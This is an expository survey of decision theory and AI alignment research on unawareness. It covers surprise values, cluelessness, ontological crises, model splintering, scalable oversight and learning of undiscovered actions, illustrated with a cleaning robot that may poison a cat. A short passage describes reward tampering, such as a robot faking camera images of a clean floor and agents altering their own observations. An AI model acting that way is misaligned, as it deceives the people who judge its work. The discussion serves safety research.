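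Vierø shows that a person's preferences can look irrational to an observer who ignores these differences. In one example, two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, but a person vaguely expects something good from the first and something bad from the second. The person prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that the person prefers a vaccine to no vaccine and also prefers no vaccine to a vaccine.

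In Vierø's model, the person may divide *x* into as many private categories as she likes, such as "something terrible" and "a minor inconvenience". Contracts and bets can't refer to these categories, because an outsider can verify that a new consequence has appeared but not how she had imagined it. The observer therefore keeps the single *x*, and lets its utility depend on the act *a* and the state *s*:

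$$V(a)=\sum_s \pi(s)\left[\sum_{c} p_s(c\mid a)\,u(c)+\Big(1-\sum_{c} p_s(c\mid a)\Big)u_x(s,a)\right]$$

Here π(*s*) is the probability of the state, and *p*ₛ(*c* | *a*) is the probability that the act leads to the known consequence *c* in that state. The remaining probability goes to the unknown, whose utility is *u*ₓ(*s*, *a*). The observer can test whether someone distinguishes between unknowns by offering her two acts that give the same known consequence in every state but one, and something unknown in that one. If she strictly prefers either act, she distinguishes between unknowns. Her choices can't show how many kinds of unknown she has in mind, because an unknown of middling value is equivalent to some gamble between the best and worst unknowns.

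This would let a robot be warier of unknown effects from solvent than from soap. But the extra freedom makes the model less informative, because if two actions might each lead to a surprise, a suitable choice of *u*ₓ can usually justify either. A designer would also have to supply many values instead of one.

### Beliefs about causes

Both of these models start from a list of actions and consequences. Halpern and colleagues start from an agent's beliefs about what causes what, which lets them follow the agent as it acts, observes the results and revises its beliefs.

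They describe the world with two kinds of variables. Factors outside the model fix the exogenous ones, and their combined values, the context *u*, are drawn afresh each period with known probabilities π(*u*). A causal model *M* has one equation for each of the other, endogenous, variables. An action *a* forces some endogenous variables to chosen values, overriding their equations, and specifies which variables the agent will observe afterwards. The agent has a probability μ(*M*) for each causal model and values an action by

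$$\mathrm{VAL}(a,\mu)=\sum_{M,u}\Big(\mathrm{UTIL}(M^a,u)+\delta\max_{a'}\mathrm{VAL}(a',\mu')\Big)\,\pi(u)\,\mu(M)$$

UTIL(*Mᵃ*, *u*) is the immediate utility if *M* is true, and δ is the discount factor. The second term is the value of the best action next period, after the agent has updated its beliefs to μ′, so an action can be worth taking for the information it reveals.

Bayes' rule is undefined when an agent observes something that all the models it believes in rule out. Halpern and colleagues handle this by giving the agent fallback beliefs for every set of models, including sets with probability 0. These describe what the agent would come to believe if it had to abandon its current beliefs, but it doesn't consciously hold them or plan around them.

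In the cobra example, the snake population is 1 without any intervention. Hunting lowers it by 1 and breeding raises it by 2. Utility is −2 for each unit of snakes, minus 1 if the governor pays for hunted snakes. His model leaves out breeding:

| | Governor's model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | no snakes, utility −1 | 2 units of snakes, utility −5 |
| No bounty | 1 unit of snakes, utility −2 | 1 unit of snakes, utility −2 |

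The governor is certain of his model, so he sees nothing to learn. He offers the bounty because he expects a utility of −1 with it and −2 without it, but he gets −5. His model can't explain the extra snakes, so he switches to his fallback beliefs, which happen to consist of the true model, and withdraws the bounty.

The governor recovers only because the modellers knew about breeding, included it among the variables and made the true model the fallback. A real governor might have blamed a wet summer and raised the bounty. In practice, an agent may discover that its model is wrong long before it has a better one.

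### False beliefs that survive and choices that never settle

Halpern and colleagues call a combination of beliefs and an action a steady state if the action is best given the beliefs and its results never change those beliefs. Withdrawing the bounty leads to a steady state with true beliefs. The tribe that performs a ritual to make the sun rise is in a steady state with false beliefs. It expects a utility of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. Both the tribe's model and the true model predict a sunrise after the ritual, so performing it can't distinguish between them. Skipping the ritual once would refute the tribe's model, but the tribe is certain that it would lose 9 units of utility and learn nothing by doing so.

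If the context never varies and the agent's fallback beliefs cover the true model, the agent always reaches a steady state, because each change of belief eliminates at least one of finitely many models. The agent's beliefs in that state can still be false, as the tribe's are.

With a random context, behaviour may never settle at all. In the third example, an agent repeatedly chooses between right and left, and each choice either pays 1 or pays nothing:

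| | Right pays | Left pays |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 75% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Model L | 50% of the time | 75% of the time |
| Truth | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |

The agent considers only models R and L. Suppose it favours R and so goes right. Each success multiplies the odds of L against R by 0.50/0.75 = 2/3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.50/0.25 = 2. Successes and failures are equally common, and one of each multiplies the odds by 4/3, so in the long run the agent becomes confident in L. It then goes left, where the same arithmetic makes it confident in R, and it keeps switching forever. Both models allow success and failure, so no single result is impossible under either, and the agent never uses its fallback beliefs. An agent that doubts its list of models only after an impossible observation will miss errors of this kind.

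### Adding the value of a surprise

So far the agent is always certain that the truth is among the models it currently believes in, even if surprises have already overturned its beliefs many times. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe a second agent that expects surprises. It has a number *v*\*, its best guess at the value of learning something unforeseeable, and a function ξ(*a*), the probability that action *a* leads to such a surprise. It values actions by

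$$\mathrm{VAL}^*(a,\mu,\xi)=\xi(a)\,v^*+(1-\xi(a))\sum_{M,u}\Big(\mathrm{UTIL}(M^a,u)+\delta\max_{a'}\mathrm{VAL}^*(a',\mu',\xi')\Big)\,\pi(u)\,\mu(M)$$

where μ′ and ξ′ are the agent's updated beliefs about causes and about the chance of surprise. In a steady state, both must stay the same.

Suppose the governor ignores the future (δ = 0), gives the bounty a 0.3 probability of a surprise and expects none without it. The bounty is worth 0.3*v*\* + 0.7 × (−1), and doing without it is worth −2. He declines the bounty if

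$$0.3v^*-0.7<-2,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad v^*<-\tfrac{1.3}{0.3}\approx-4.3$$

The actual result, −5, is below this threshold, so a governor who guessed *v*\* correctly would decline, though only narrowly (−2.2 against −2). For any surprise probability ξ, the threshold is −1 − 1/ξ, which is −11 when ξ = 0.1 and −101 when ξ = 0.01. Even with *v*\* = −5, he would decline only if he put the probability of a surprise above one in four.

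Setting *v*\* to zero would raise the value of the bounty from −1 to −0.7, so the possibility of a surprise would make the governor keener to go ahead. The probability of a surprise also has to differ between actions to affect his choice. If he thought a surprise equally likely with and without the bounty, 0.3*v*\* would be part of the value of both options, and he would choose the bounty whatever *v*\* was. An agent that knows its model is incomplete but has no idea which actions are more likely to lead to surprises therefore chooses as it would if it had never considered them.

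The cleaning robot has the same problem from room to room. If soap never causes a surprise and solvent causes one with probability 0.05, solvent is worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05*v*\*, so the robot switches to soap once *v*\* is below −3.1. That protects the cat, but the robot also stops using solvent in the empty garage, unless it has reason to expect fewer surprises there. ξ also covers only surprises that the agent observes. If the robot looks only at the floor, it could poison the cat without seeing anything its model fails to explain.

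Caution about the unknown would not help the tribe either. If the tribe also ignores the future and assigns a 0.1 probability to a surprise from skipping the ritual, it will skip only if 0.1*v*\* exceeds 9, so *v*\* must be above 90. The tribe needs to expect surprises much better than anything in its model, whereas the governor needs to expect surprises much worse than anything in his. A low *v*\* prevents both harmful experiments and the experiments that would expose a false belief.

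### Where *v*\* could come from

Halpern and colleagues leave *v*\* to the agent's own judgement. One could infer it from people's choices, as Karni and Vierø do with the utility of *x*. This would show how much someone fears the unknown but not whether the fear is justified, so a robot that copied an overconfident designer's *v*\* would be just as overconfident.

Past surprises are a better guide if there are enough similar ones. Karni and Vierø suggest that their method also applies to consequences a person knows about in general but forgets when making a particular decision. A company that had installed a thousand cleaning robots could count how often its checklists had missed something and what the omissions had cost. These records would be much less useful for a new kind of machine. Halpern and colleagues include a rule for updating ξ after each observation but none for updating *v*\*,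 so a governor badly harmed by his first surprise would make the next decision with the same *v*\*.

A designer could also set *v*\* deliberately, for example to the value of the worst outcome she can imagine. This is close to worst-case choice, and it makes the robot avoid almost any action that might lead to a surprise. It may be reasonable when a safe alternative exists, but an outcome she hasn't imagined may be even worse.

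### When the options have no ranking

If the reasonable values of *v*\* all lie on the same side of −4.3, the governor knows what to do. If they run from −20 to 20, the bounty is better for some values and worse for others. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers such cases under the maximality rule, which rejects an option only if some alternative has higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. Mogensen argues that this rule conflicts with many of the priority rankings proposed by effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good, because the indirect effects of our actions are so important and so hard to assess.

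In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) restates a 2025 argument that makes unawareness the main source of the difficulty. The argument concerns impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone affected by their actions, however distant in space or time. It has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealized version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would assign the preferred action a higher expected value. Second, if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no such reason. Third, because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse. It follows from these premises that no action is preferable to any other on impartial grounds. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, remain.

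DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options when they pursue local goals in familiar domains. Trusting their judgement there is justified when they deeply understand the mechanisms and have consistently succeeded in similar situations. Someone choosing soap for a kitchen floor easily meets both conditions, but may meet neither when choosing a new solvent, even though the kitchen is familiar.

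Richard Ngo asks why the argument doesn't also apply to everyday decisions, where people overlook things too. DiGiovanni replies that a comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, which is true of effects on the whole future but not of most errands. This test is sensible, but it needs case-by-case judgement. For example, the cobra bounty was a local policy, and the governor would probably have said that he understood snakes and money.

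Other critics say that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, since nobody knows which will dominate. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which will dominate is no reason to think they are exactly equal, and that each new discovery should change what we expect of the effects still unknown. The governor's case supports this, because exact cancellation would amount to one particular value of *v*\*, and he has no evidence favoring that value. Gregory Lewis proposes, more modestly, that intuitions only slightly better than chance would be enough to rank the options. DiGiovanni doubts that we have direct evidence of even this much accuracy on such a scale, and adds that the possibilities that occur to us may be a biased sample.

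The first premise is more open to challenge. In *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (2026), James Aitchison denies that impartial reasons have to rest on an estimate of total welfare. Magnus Vinding gives the example of a stranger in torment, whom we would rightly help without knowing whether this reduces suffering overall. DiGiovanni, who discusses the example in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, can agree that we should help and still deny that the reason is an impartial comparison of all the consequences. So the dispute is partly about what counts as an impartial reason.

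In *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), Toby Crisford replies on practical grounds that if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that someone who accepted the argument would have grounds to give more weight to other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, so assuming it is wrong could change what she does.

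Two further replies won prizes in an essay competition that drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that under the maximality rule, a single dissenting set of probabilities can undo a preference that all the others support. Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One version takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. If one option's value lies between 2 and 10 and the other's between −1 and 5, the midpoints are 6 and 2, the half-widths are 4 and 3, and the degree is 4/7, or about 0.57. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found graded preferences interesting but thought the edges of such ranges "hopelessly fuzzy". This is a serious difficulty because the formula uses only those edges.

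Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, argued that even someone who accepts ranges of value must rank some options. Suppose two sets of probabilities are reasonable:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 | 5 |

The maximality rule can't rank A, B and C. But the coin toss is better than C on both sets of probabilities, so an impartial altruist has reason to prefer it to C. The conclusion that no action is ever preferable to any other is therefore too strong, if randomizing counts as an action. Thornley would then choose an option that is uniquely best on at least one set, here A or B. Clifton replied that being best on one set is a very weak reason to choose an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI lab might be best on one set and terrible on another, where leaving to campaign for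 a pause in AI development is better. Clifton also doubted that people can tell in practice which of their options resemble C.

The three judges, Clifton, Mogensen and DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. Since one of them wrote the argument and another had published its forerunner, their verdict is only weak evidence that the replies fail. Thornley's example does refute the most general form of the conclusion, but it doesn't help in choosing between A and B.

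## Worked examples of goals whose world model is replaced

When the governor in the cobra example learns about breeding, his beliefs change, but he still wants few snakes at low cost. A larger discovery can leave an agent with a new model that does not include the thing it wanted. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what its environment contains.

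Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designer can state this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model whose basic description doesn't mention atoms, its utility function no longer refers to anything in the model. The designer could forbid the agent to change its model, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. The designer may also be unable to write a new utility function by hand, because she may not understand a model the agent learned for itself. *Embedded Agency* treats this problem as part of a wider one: an agent needs models at several levels of detail, which don't match perfectly and may contradict each other.

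### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposes a repair for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. The matrix *T*ˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action *x*, and the matrix *A* contains the probability of each reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and sensor readings.

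The repair uses a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s*′ is then an average of old utilities:

$$U_1(s')=\sum_s \phi(s\mid s')\,U_0(s)$$

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should pair up the matching states, and if their structures are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse of φ despite the notation.

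Each model should then be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimize a sum of KL divergences:

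$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Each column of these matrices is a probability distribution, and *D* adds up the KL divergences between matching columns.

### The corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

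De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and makes small improvements until none helps. The search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
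| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Translated utility** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old and new ends match because only an end cell produces an end reading. The new middle cell is equally far from both ends, so it maps about equally to the two old middle cells. The agent should still go to the right end, which agrees with intuition.

This example is easy because the agent's goal is at an end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, its translated utilities would be the "Old cell 3" row of the table, and it would go to new cell 4, one step from the right end. But the designer may have chosen old cell 3 because it was two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, that position is new cell 3, whose translated utility is only 0.496. Both descriptions fit old cell 3, so she had no reason to say which she meant.

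De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. In practice, de Blanc expects a programmer to specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. This would prepare the agent for every ontology in the family, but not for one the programmer had failed to imagine.

### An outcome unlike anything in the old model

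The fifth cell closely resembles the other four. A poisoned cat does not resemble a clean or a dirty floor, yet φ has to express it as a mixture of the two. The weights in the mixture are never negative and sum to 1, so

$$\min_s U_0(s)\;\le\;U_1(s')\;\le\;\max_s U_0(s)$$

No new state can have a lower utility than the worst old state or a higher one than the best. The cleaning robot's old utilities are 1 for "clean" and 0 for "dirty", so it cannot assign a utility below 0 to anything it discovers, even though the household values a clean floor with a poisoned cat at 1 − 10 = −9.

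The actual translation would be worse than this limit requires. If the robot's sensors cover only the floor, a clean floor with a poisoned cat gives the same readings as the old state "clean" and responds to the robot's actions in the same way. The best map therefore sends the poisoned-cat state to "clean", which has a utility of 1. The robot could learn that solvent poisons cats, translate its goal correctly by de Blanc's criterion, and still value solvent at 0.9 and soap at 0.7.

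The designer could override the criterion and map every state with a poisoned cat to "dirty", the worst state available. If solvent poisons the cat with probability *q*, whether or not the stain comes off, solvent is worth 0.9(1 − *q*). The robot would switch to soap only if *q* were above 0.22, whereas the household would want it to switch at 0.02.

A better sensor can make the method fail completely. Suppose the robot has a microphone, and its old model gave a yowl zero probability in every state. In the new model, poisoned cats yowl. No mixture of old states can produce a yowl, so the KL divergence is infinite for every φ and there is no best map. The designer could give yowls a tiny probability in each old state, but the method would again map the poisoned cat to some mixture of "clean" and "dirty".

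She could also add to the old model a catch-all state with a utility of, say, −20. That would lower the limit, but she would have to choose that utility in advance, as with Karni and Vierø's *u*(*x*). She would also have to specify how the state responds to actions and what readings it produces, because φ matches states by their behaviour.

### Goals defined over percepts

An agent's percepts are the readings it receives from its sensors. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the agent changes its model, so a utility function defined over them never needs translating. AIXI, for example, maximizes the numbers it receives through a reward channel. Halpern and colleagues make a related assumption when they suggest that it is reasonable to expect an agent to observe its own utility, whatever else it observes.

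De Blanc objects that designers care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for these. An agent might manipulate the system that produces the signal, as when a robot rewarded for images of a clean floor holds a photograph of one in front of its camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites Ring and Orseau's argument that agents will deliberately alter their own observations in this way. It proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the environment instead, with a specification that picks out certain objects in the model. If nothing matches the specification, the agent either fails or keeps searching. The proposal addresses the photograph problem, but the goal again depends on what the agent's model contains.

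Percepts have one advantage over a translated utility function. A person who controls the reward can withhold it when she sees a sick cat, even though no designer listed that outcome. But she can do so only after the harm, and only if she notices it.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong's idea of model splintering also concerns the step from one imperfect model to the next, but it allows a goal to have several translations. Armstrong describes a model by three things:

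- **Features** are the properties that the model uses, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.
- **Environments** are the combinations of feature values for which the model is meant to work.
- **Probabilities** connect the features, so that knowing some of them allows predictions about others.

A new model refines an old one if it covers at least the same environments and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike, while the van der Waals equation adds a feature for the space the molecules take up, so "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. A map *q* links these finer environments to the old ones. Refinement in Armstrong's sense can also include expansion, because the new model may contain environments that *q* does not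 link to any old ones.

A reward function *R*\* for the new model is a "refactoring" of the old one, *R*, if the two agree wherever *q* applies:

$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))$$

The goal splinters if several natural refactorings disagree about the remaining environments. Suppose that the designer of the cleaning robot tacitly assumed a healthy cat, so that *q* links only environments with a healthy cat to "clean" and "dirty". All three of these reward functions then fit the old goal perfectly:

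| | Clean floor, healthy cat | Dirty floor, healthy cat | Clean floor, poisoned cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a clean floor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward a clean floor only if the cat is healthy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward a clean floor and penalize poisoning | 1 | 0 | −9 |

Unlike de Blanc's average, a refactoring can give the poisoned cat its true value of −9. However, the old goal provides no basis for choosing this row over the others. If "clean" had always included clean floors with poisoned cats, *q* would link the last column to "clean", and the definition would require a reward of 1.

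Armstrong needs the word "natural" to exclude contrived refactorings, such as one that rewards clean floors except in a particular house. Naturalness roughly means simplicity, but how simple a rule is depends on the features used to describe it. A rule that is simple in terms of temperature may be complicated in terms of departures from a standard temperature.

An agent that finds its goal splintering could act cautiously or ask a person which translation to use, but it can notice the splintering only if its model contains the relevant feature. If the robot doesn't represent the cat, all three reward functions are the same to it, so it has no reason to ask. Changing to a better model may not alert an agent either. AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability from one program to another, as it does after every observation.

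A goal can also become ambiguous when the world model stays the same. If an image classifier has seen only black cats and white dogs, its training doesn't determine how it should label a white cat, even though the input format and the two labels haven't changed.

Asking a person what she means helps only if she has an answer. People in many societies treated honour as a single, clear thing, but it has since split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, readiness for vengeance and more. If an ancient Greek had told a machine to increase honour, the machine could not have resolved the ambiguity just by asking what the Greek had meant. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) proposes extending a system's learned concepts and values past such splits, and describes continual retraining during deployment as essential. But retraining can correct the robot's treatment of cats only if the new data reflects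 the harm.

### Later work on translating between models

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* lets each of an agent's hypotheses have its own ontology of physical states, while all the hypotheses also refer to computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. A goal stated in terms of computations could therefore still apply after the agent adopts a new theory of physics. But to protect the cat this way, the designer would have to think of its suffering and describe it as a computation.

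Other work considers cases where a person and an AI system have different world models at the same time. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend on latent variables, meaning things in a person's model that she may not observe directly. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. If one world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, she may rank the two equally, although she would much prefer the world without it.

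Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to recover a person's values from such mistaken feedback. In their framework, the value of a course of events ξ is

$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega)$$

where λ_ω(ξ) is the strength of feature ω and *R*(ω) is how much the person likes it. Her feedback uses the strengths she believes in, which may differ from the true ones. A linear ontology translation expresses each of her features as a weighted sum of the AI system's features. Lang and Forré prove that if one translation works for both the true strengths and her beliefs, the system's model can represent her values and her feedback. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity within that model, the system can recover her values without knowing her exact list of features.

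In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores computer code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She misses the only vulnerability in four blocks of code, so her scores are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Lang and Forré add a fifth block, which contains a vulnerability that she notices and otherwise has the same features as the block she misjudged. The difference between her scores for these two blocks is the value she gives to a vulnerability. This works only because the system has accurate information about what she believed about each block.

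The same calculation would give the cleaning robot the correct penalty of −10 after the household recognized a single case of the poisoning. Feature values can be any number, so de Blanc's lower limit doesn't apply. But until someone recognizes a case, the feedback doesn't constrain the penalty at all.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition under which a concept in one agent's model is sure to have a counterpart in another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent has a latent variable that explains all of the dependence between the two parts, so once the agent knows the latent, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. The paper proves that Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if *X*₁ alone and *X*₂ alone each determine her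 latent. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent. An approximate version of the theorem allows for small errors.

Temperature approximately meets the condition. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be estimated from any sizeable part of it, and once the temperature is known, distant parts give almost no further information about each other. De Blanc's temperature-controlling agent could therefore keep its goal under quantum physics, as long as the new model makes the same predictions about those parts of the gas and explains the dependence between them. This is a substantial improvement on matching states by hill climbing, but many pairs of variables have no such latent variable. The theorem also applies to concepts, not utilities, so the robot's concept of a clean floor might carry over perfectly without determining how bad a poisoned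 cat is.

Researchers who study causal abstraction measure how well a coarse causal model stands in for a detailed one. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a map from the detailed model to the coarse one and, for each intervention, an error that measures how far the two models are from being consistent. This resembles de Blanc's requirement that each model simulate the other. In the solvent example, a map that includes the floor but omits the cat would have zero error, because solvent cleans the floor equally often in both models.

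## Theorems on learning when actions and states are still undiscovered

De Blanc and Armstrong consider agents that have already acquired a better model, but an agent must first learn what its old model lacked. Several theorems in reinforcement learning address whether an agent that knows that its list of actions or states is incomplete can complete the list by searching, and how much reward it loses in the process.

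### Searching for missing actions

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) extend the standard Markov decision process to an agent that initially knows only some of the states and actions. They regard missing states as the easier problem, because an agent that knows all its actions can discover new states by acting. An agent can't discover a missing action this way, because it can only take actions it already knows. The model therefore adds an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action.

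The discovery probability *D*(*j*, *t*) is the chance that the *t*-th attempt to explore in a state succeeds, if *j* actions remain undiscovered there and all earlier attempts have failed. It never falls as *j* rises. It can rise with *t* if failures narrow the search, as when someone feeling for the power button on a new phone rules out one spot after another. It can also fall with *t*, as when someone looking for a proof grows more doubtful that one exists after each failure. If exploring means testing a random candidate from a fixed collection, *D* doesn't change with *t*.

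An agent can learn to play near-optimally if, for any margin ε and any failure probability δ, it eventually earns an average reward within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. Whether it can do so depends on the sum of the discovery probabilities when one action is missing:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} D(1,t)$$

If this sum is finite, every *D*(1, *t*) is below 1, and a missing action could be better than everything the agent knows, then no algorithm is guaranteed to come within a certain fixed distance of the best reward. (If there is only one state, the sum that must be finite is instead that of *D*(*j*, *t*), where *j* is the number of missing actions.) If the sum is infinite, an algorithm called URMAX learns to play near-optimally.

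Suppose the cleaning robot always faces a stained floor and knows only soap, which earns 0.7. It also knows that exactly one other action exists and that this action earns 1, but not what the action is. Let *D*(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)². The probability that the first *t* attempts all fail is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{k+2}{k+1}=\frac{t+2}{2(t+1)}$$

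because neighbouring factors cancel. This is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.545 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls to one half. The robot's expected reward therefore can't exceed (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85, however long it searches. The missing action stays out of reach although the robot knows exactly what it is worth.

### How URMAX searches and how long it takes

URMAX extends an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which is optimistic about anything it has not tried enough. Until it has taken an action in a given state many times, it assumes that the action leads to the maximum reward. URMAX treats exploring in the same way until it has explored *K*₀ times in a state without success, where *K*₀ is the smallest number for which

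$$\sum_{t=1}^{K_0} D(1,t)\;\ge\;\ln\frac{4N}{\delta}$$

and *N* is an upper bound on the number of states. Since 1 − *x* is never more than e^(−*x*), the chance that all *K*₀ attempts miss an existing action is at most δ/4*N*. With one state, δ = 0.1 and a constant discovery probability of 1 percent, *K*₀ is 369. If the infinite sum is finite, it may never reach the required level, and then no number of attempts is enough.

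The agent doesn't need to know the number of states or actions or the maximum reward, because URMAX starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. URMAX therefore never finishes, and the agent can't tell when its behaviour has become good enough.

The time needed depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum over the first *T* attempts is at least *m*₁ ln *T* + *m*₂, for some constants with *m*₁ above 0, URMAX needs only polynomial time. This means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/δ, 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, and the time that a fully informed agent would need to reach a similar average. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, state that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If the sum grows only like ln ln *T*, learning can take exponential time. Four examples show the difference:

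| Chance that the action is still hidden after *t* attempts | Growth of the sum | Attempts to reduce this chance to 1% | Attempts to reduce it to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | like *T* | 459 | 1,375 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | like ln *T* | 99 | 999,999 |
| 1/(1 + ln(*t* + 1)) | like ln ln *T* | about 10⁴³ | about 10^434,294 |
| (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)) | stays below 0.65 | impossible | impossible |

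The first two rows are polynomial cases. The third is exponential, so the agent will eventually find the action, but not in a practical amount of time.

The theorems assume that the agent knows *D*, which is their main weakness as a guide to practice. Whether the infinite sum of discovery probabilities converges depends on future attempts. A record of a thousand failures would look the same whether the discovery probability then kept falling like 1/(*t* + 1)² or leveled off at some tiny constant. Halpern, Rong and Saxena describe *D* as the agent's subjective probability, so an agent that is wrong about *D* may stop searching too early while believing that it has a guarantee.

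*D* is easiest to justify when the set of candidate actions is finite and well understood. When the task is learning to fly a helicopter, for example, a designer can divide the controls into finitely many settings and test combinations at random, which makes *D* constant. But this designer can already describe every candidate and just doesn't know which ones are useful, which is much closer to ordinary uncertainty than to never having thought of steam.

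A longer version of *MDPs with Unawareness*, also from 2010, shows what can happen if discovery gets harder when more actions are missing. Let *D*(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*), so that when *j* actions are missing, the chance of finding nothing in *t* attempts is *j*/(*t* + *j*), and let the *i*-th action earn *i*. An agent that knows there are at most ten actions needs 90 failed attempts to reduce the chance of having missed something to 10 percent. Without such a bound, even a long search that finds nothing is very poor evidence that the list is complete, because there might be nine times as many hidden actions as the agent has made attempts. In that case, the search would find nothing with probability 0.9, and the agent could be earning less than a tenth of the available reward.

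### A robot that learned to walk

Rong and colleagues applied URMAX to a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints, which had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, 5 metres away. Each action was a sequence of four movements. With three possible positions for each of the six most important joints, there were (3⁶)⁴ = 282,429,536,481 candidate actions. Nearly all of them would be useless, so the robot had to discover the few that moved it without making it fall.

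In 24 hours, random testing found 89 useful actions at this level of detail and 131 at a coarser one. Hints from a human expert raised the number to 180, while bad hints made the robot do worse than random testing. The robot's best way of walking was backwards, at 0.084 metres per second, compared with a best known speed of 0.341 for that model. A program that tried random sequences of actions never reached the edge without falling. The team ran only one trial of each method, so the comparison between methods is weak evidence. But the experiment shows that an agent can build a useful list of actions from a very short one.

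The robot's discoveries were safe because Rong and colleagues exclude useless actions from the set to be discovered. They call an action useless if it destroys the robot, leaves it out of control or changes nothing. The robot becomes aware of an action by simulating it, so it learns without breaking anything that a quick turn makes it fall. This is a sensible way to search if the simulator represents the danger, but a simulator with floors and no cats would classify solvent as useful even if it harmed cats.

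### An expert who names what is missing

In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides replace the explore action with an expert who can reveal missing actions and missing state variables. The expert knows the true problem, never makes mistakes and shares a formal language with the agent, but says as little as possible. There are three ways for the agent to learn of something new:

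- If the agent has been doing badly for a while, the expert tells it which action would have been better in the last step, and the agent may never have heard of that action.
- If two pieces of advice seem to contradict each other, the agent asks which variable differed between the two occasions.
- If no reward function over the known variables fits the rewards received, the agent asks for another variable that affects reward.

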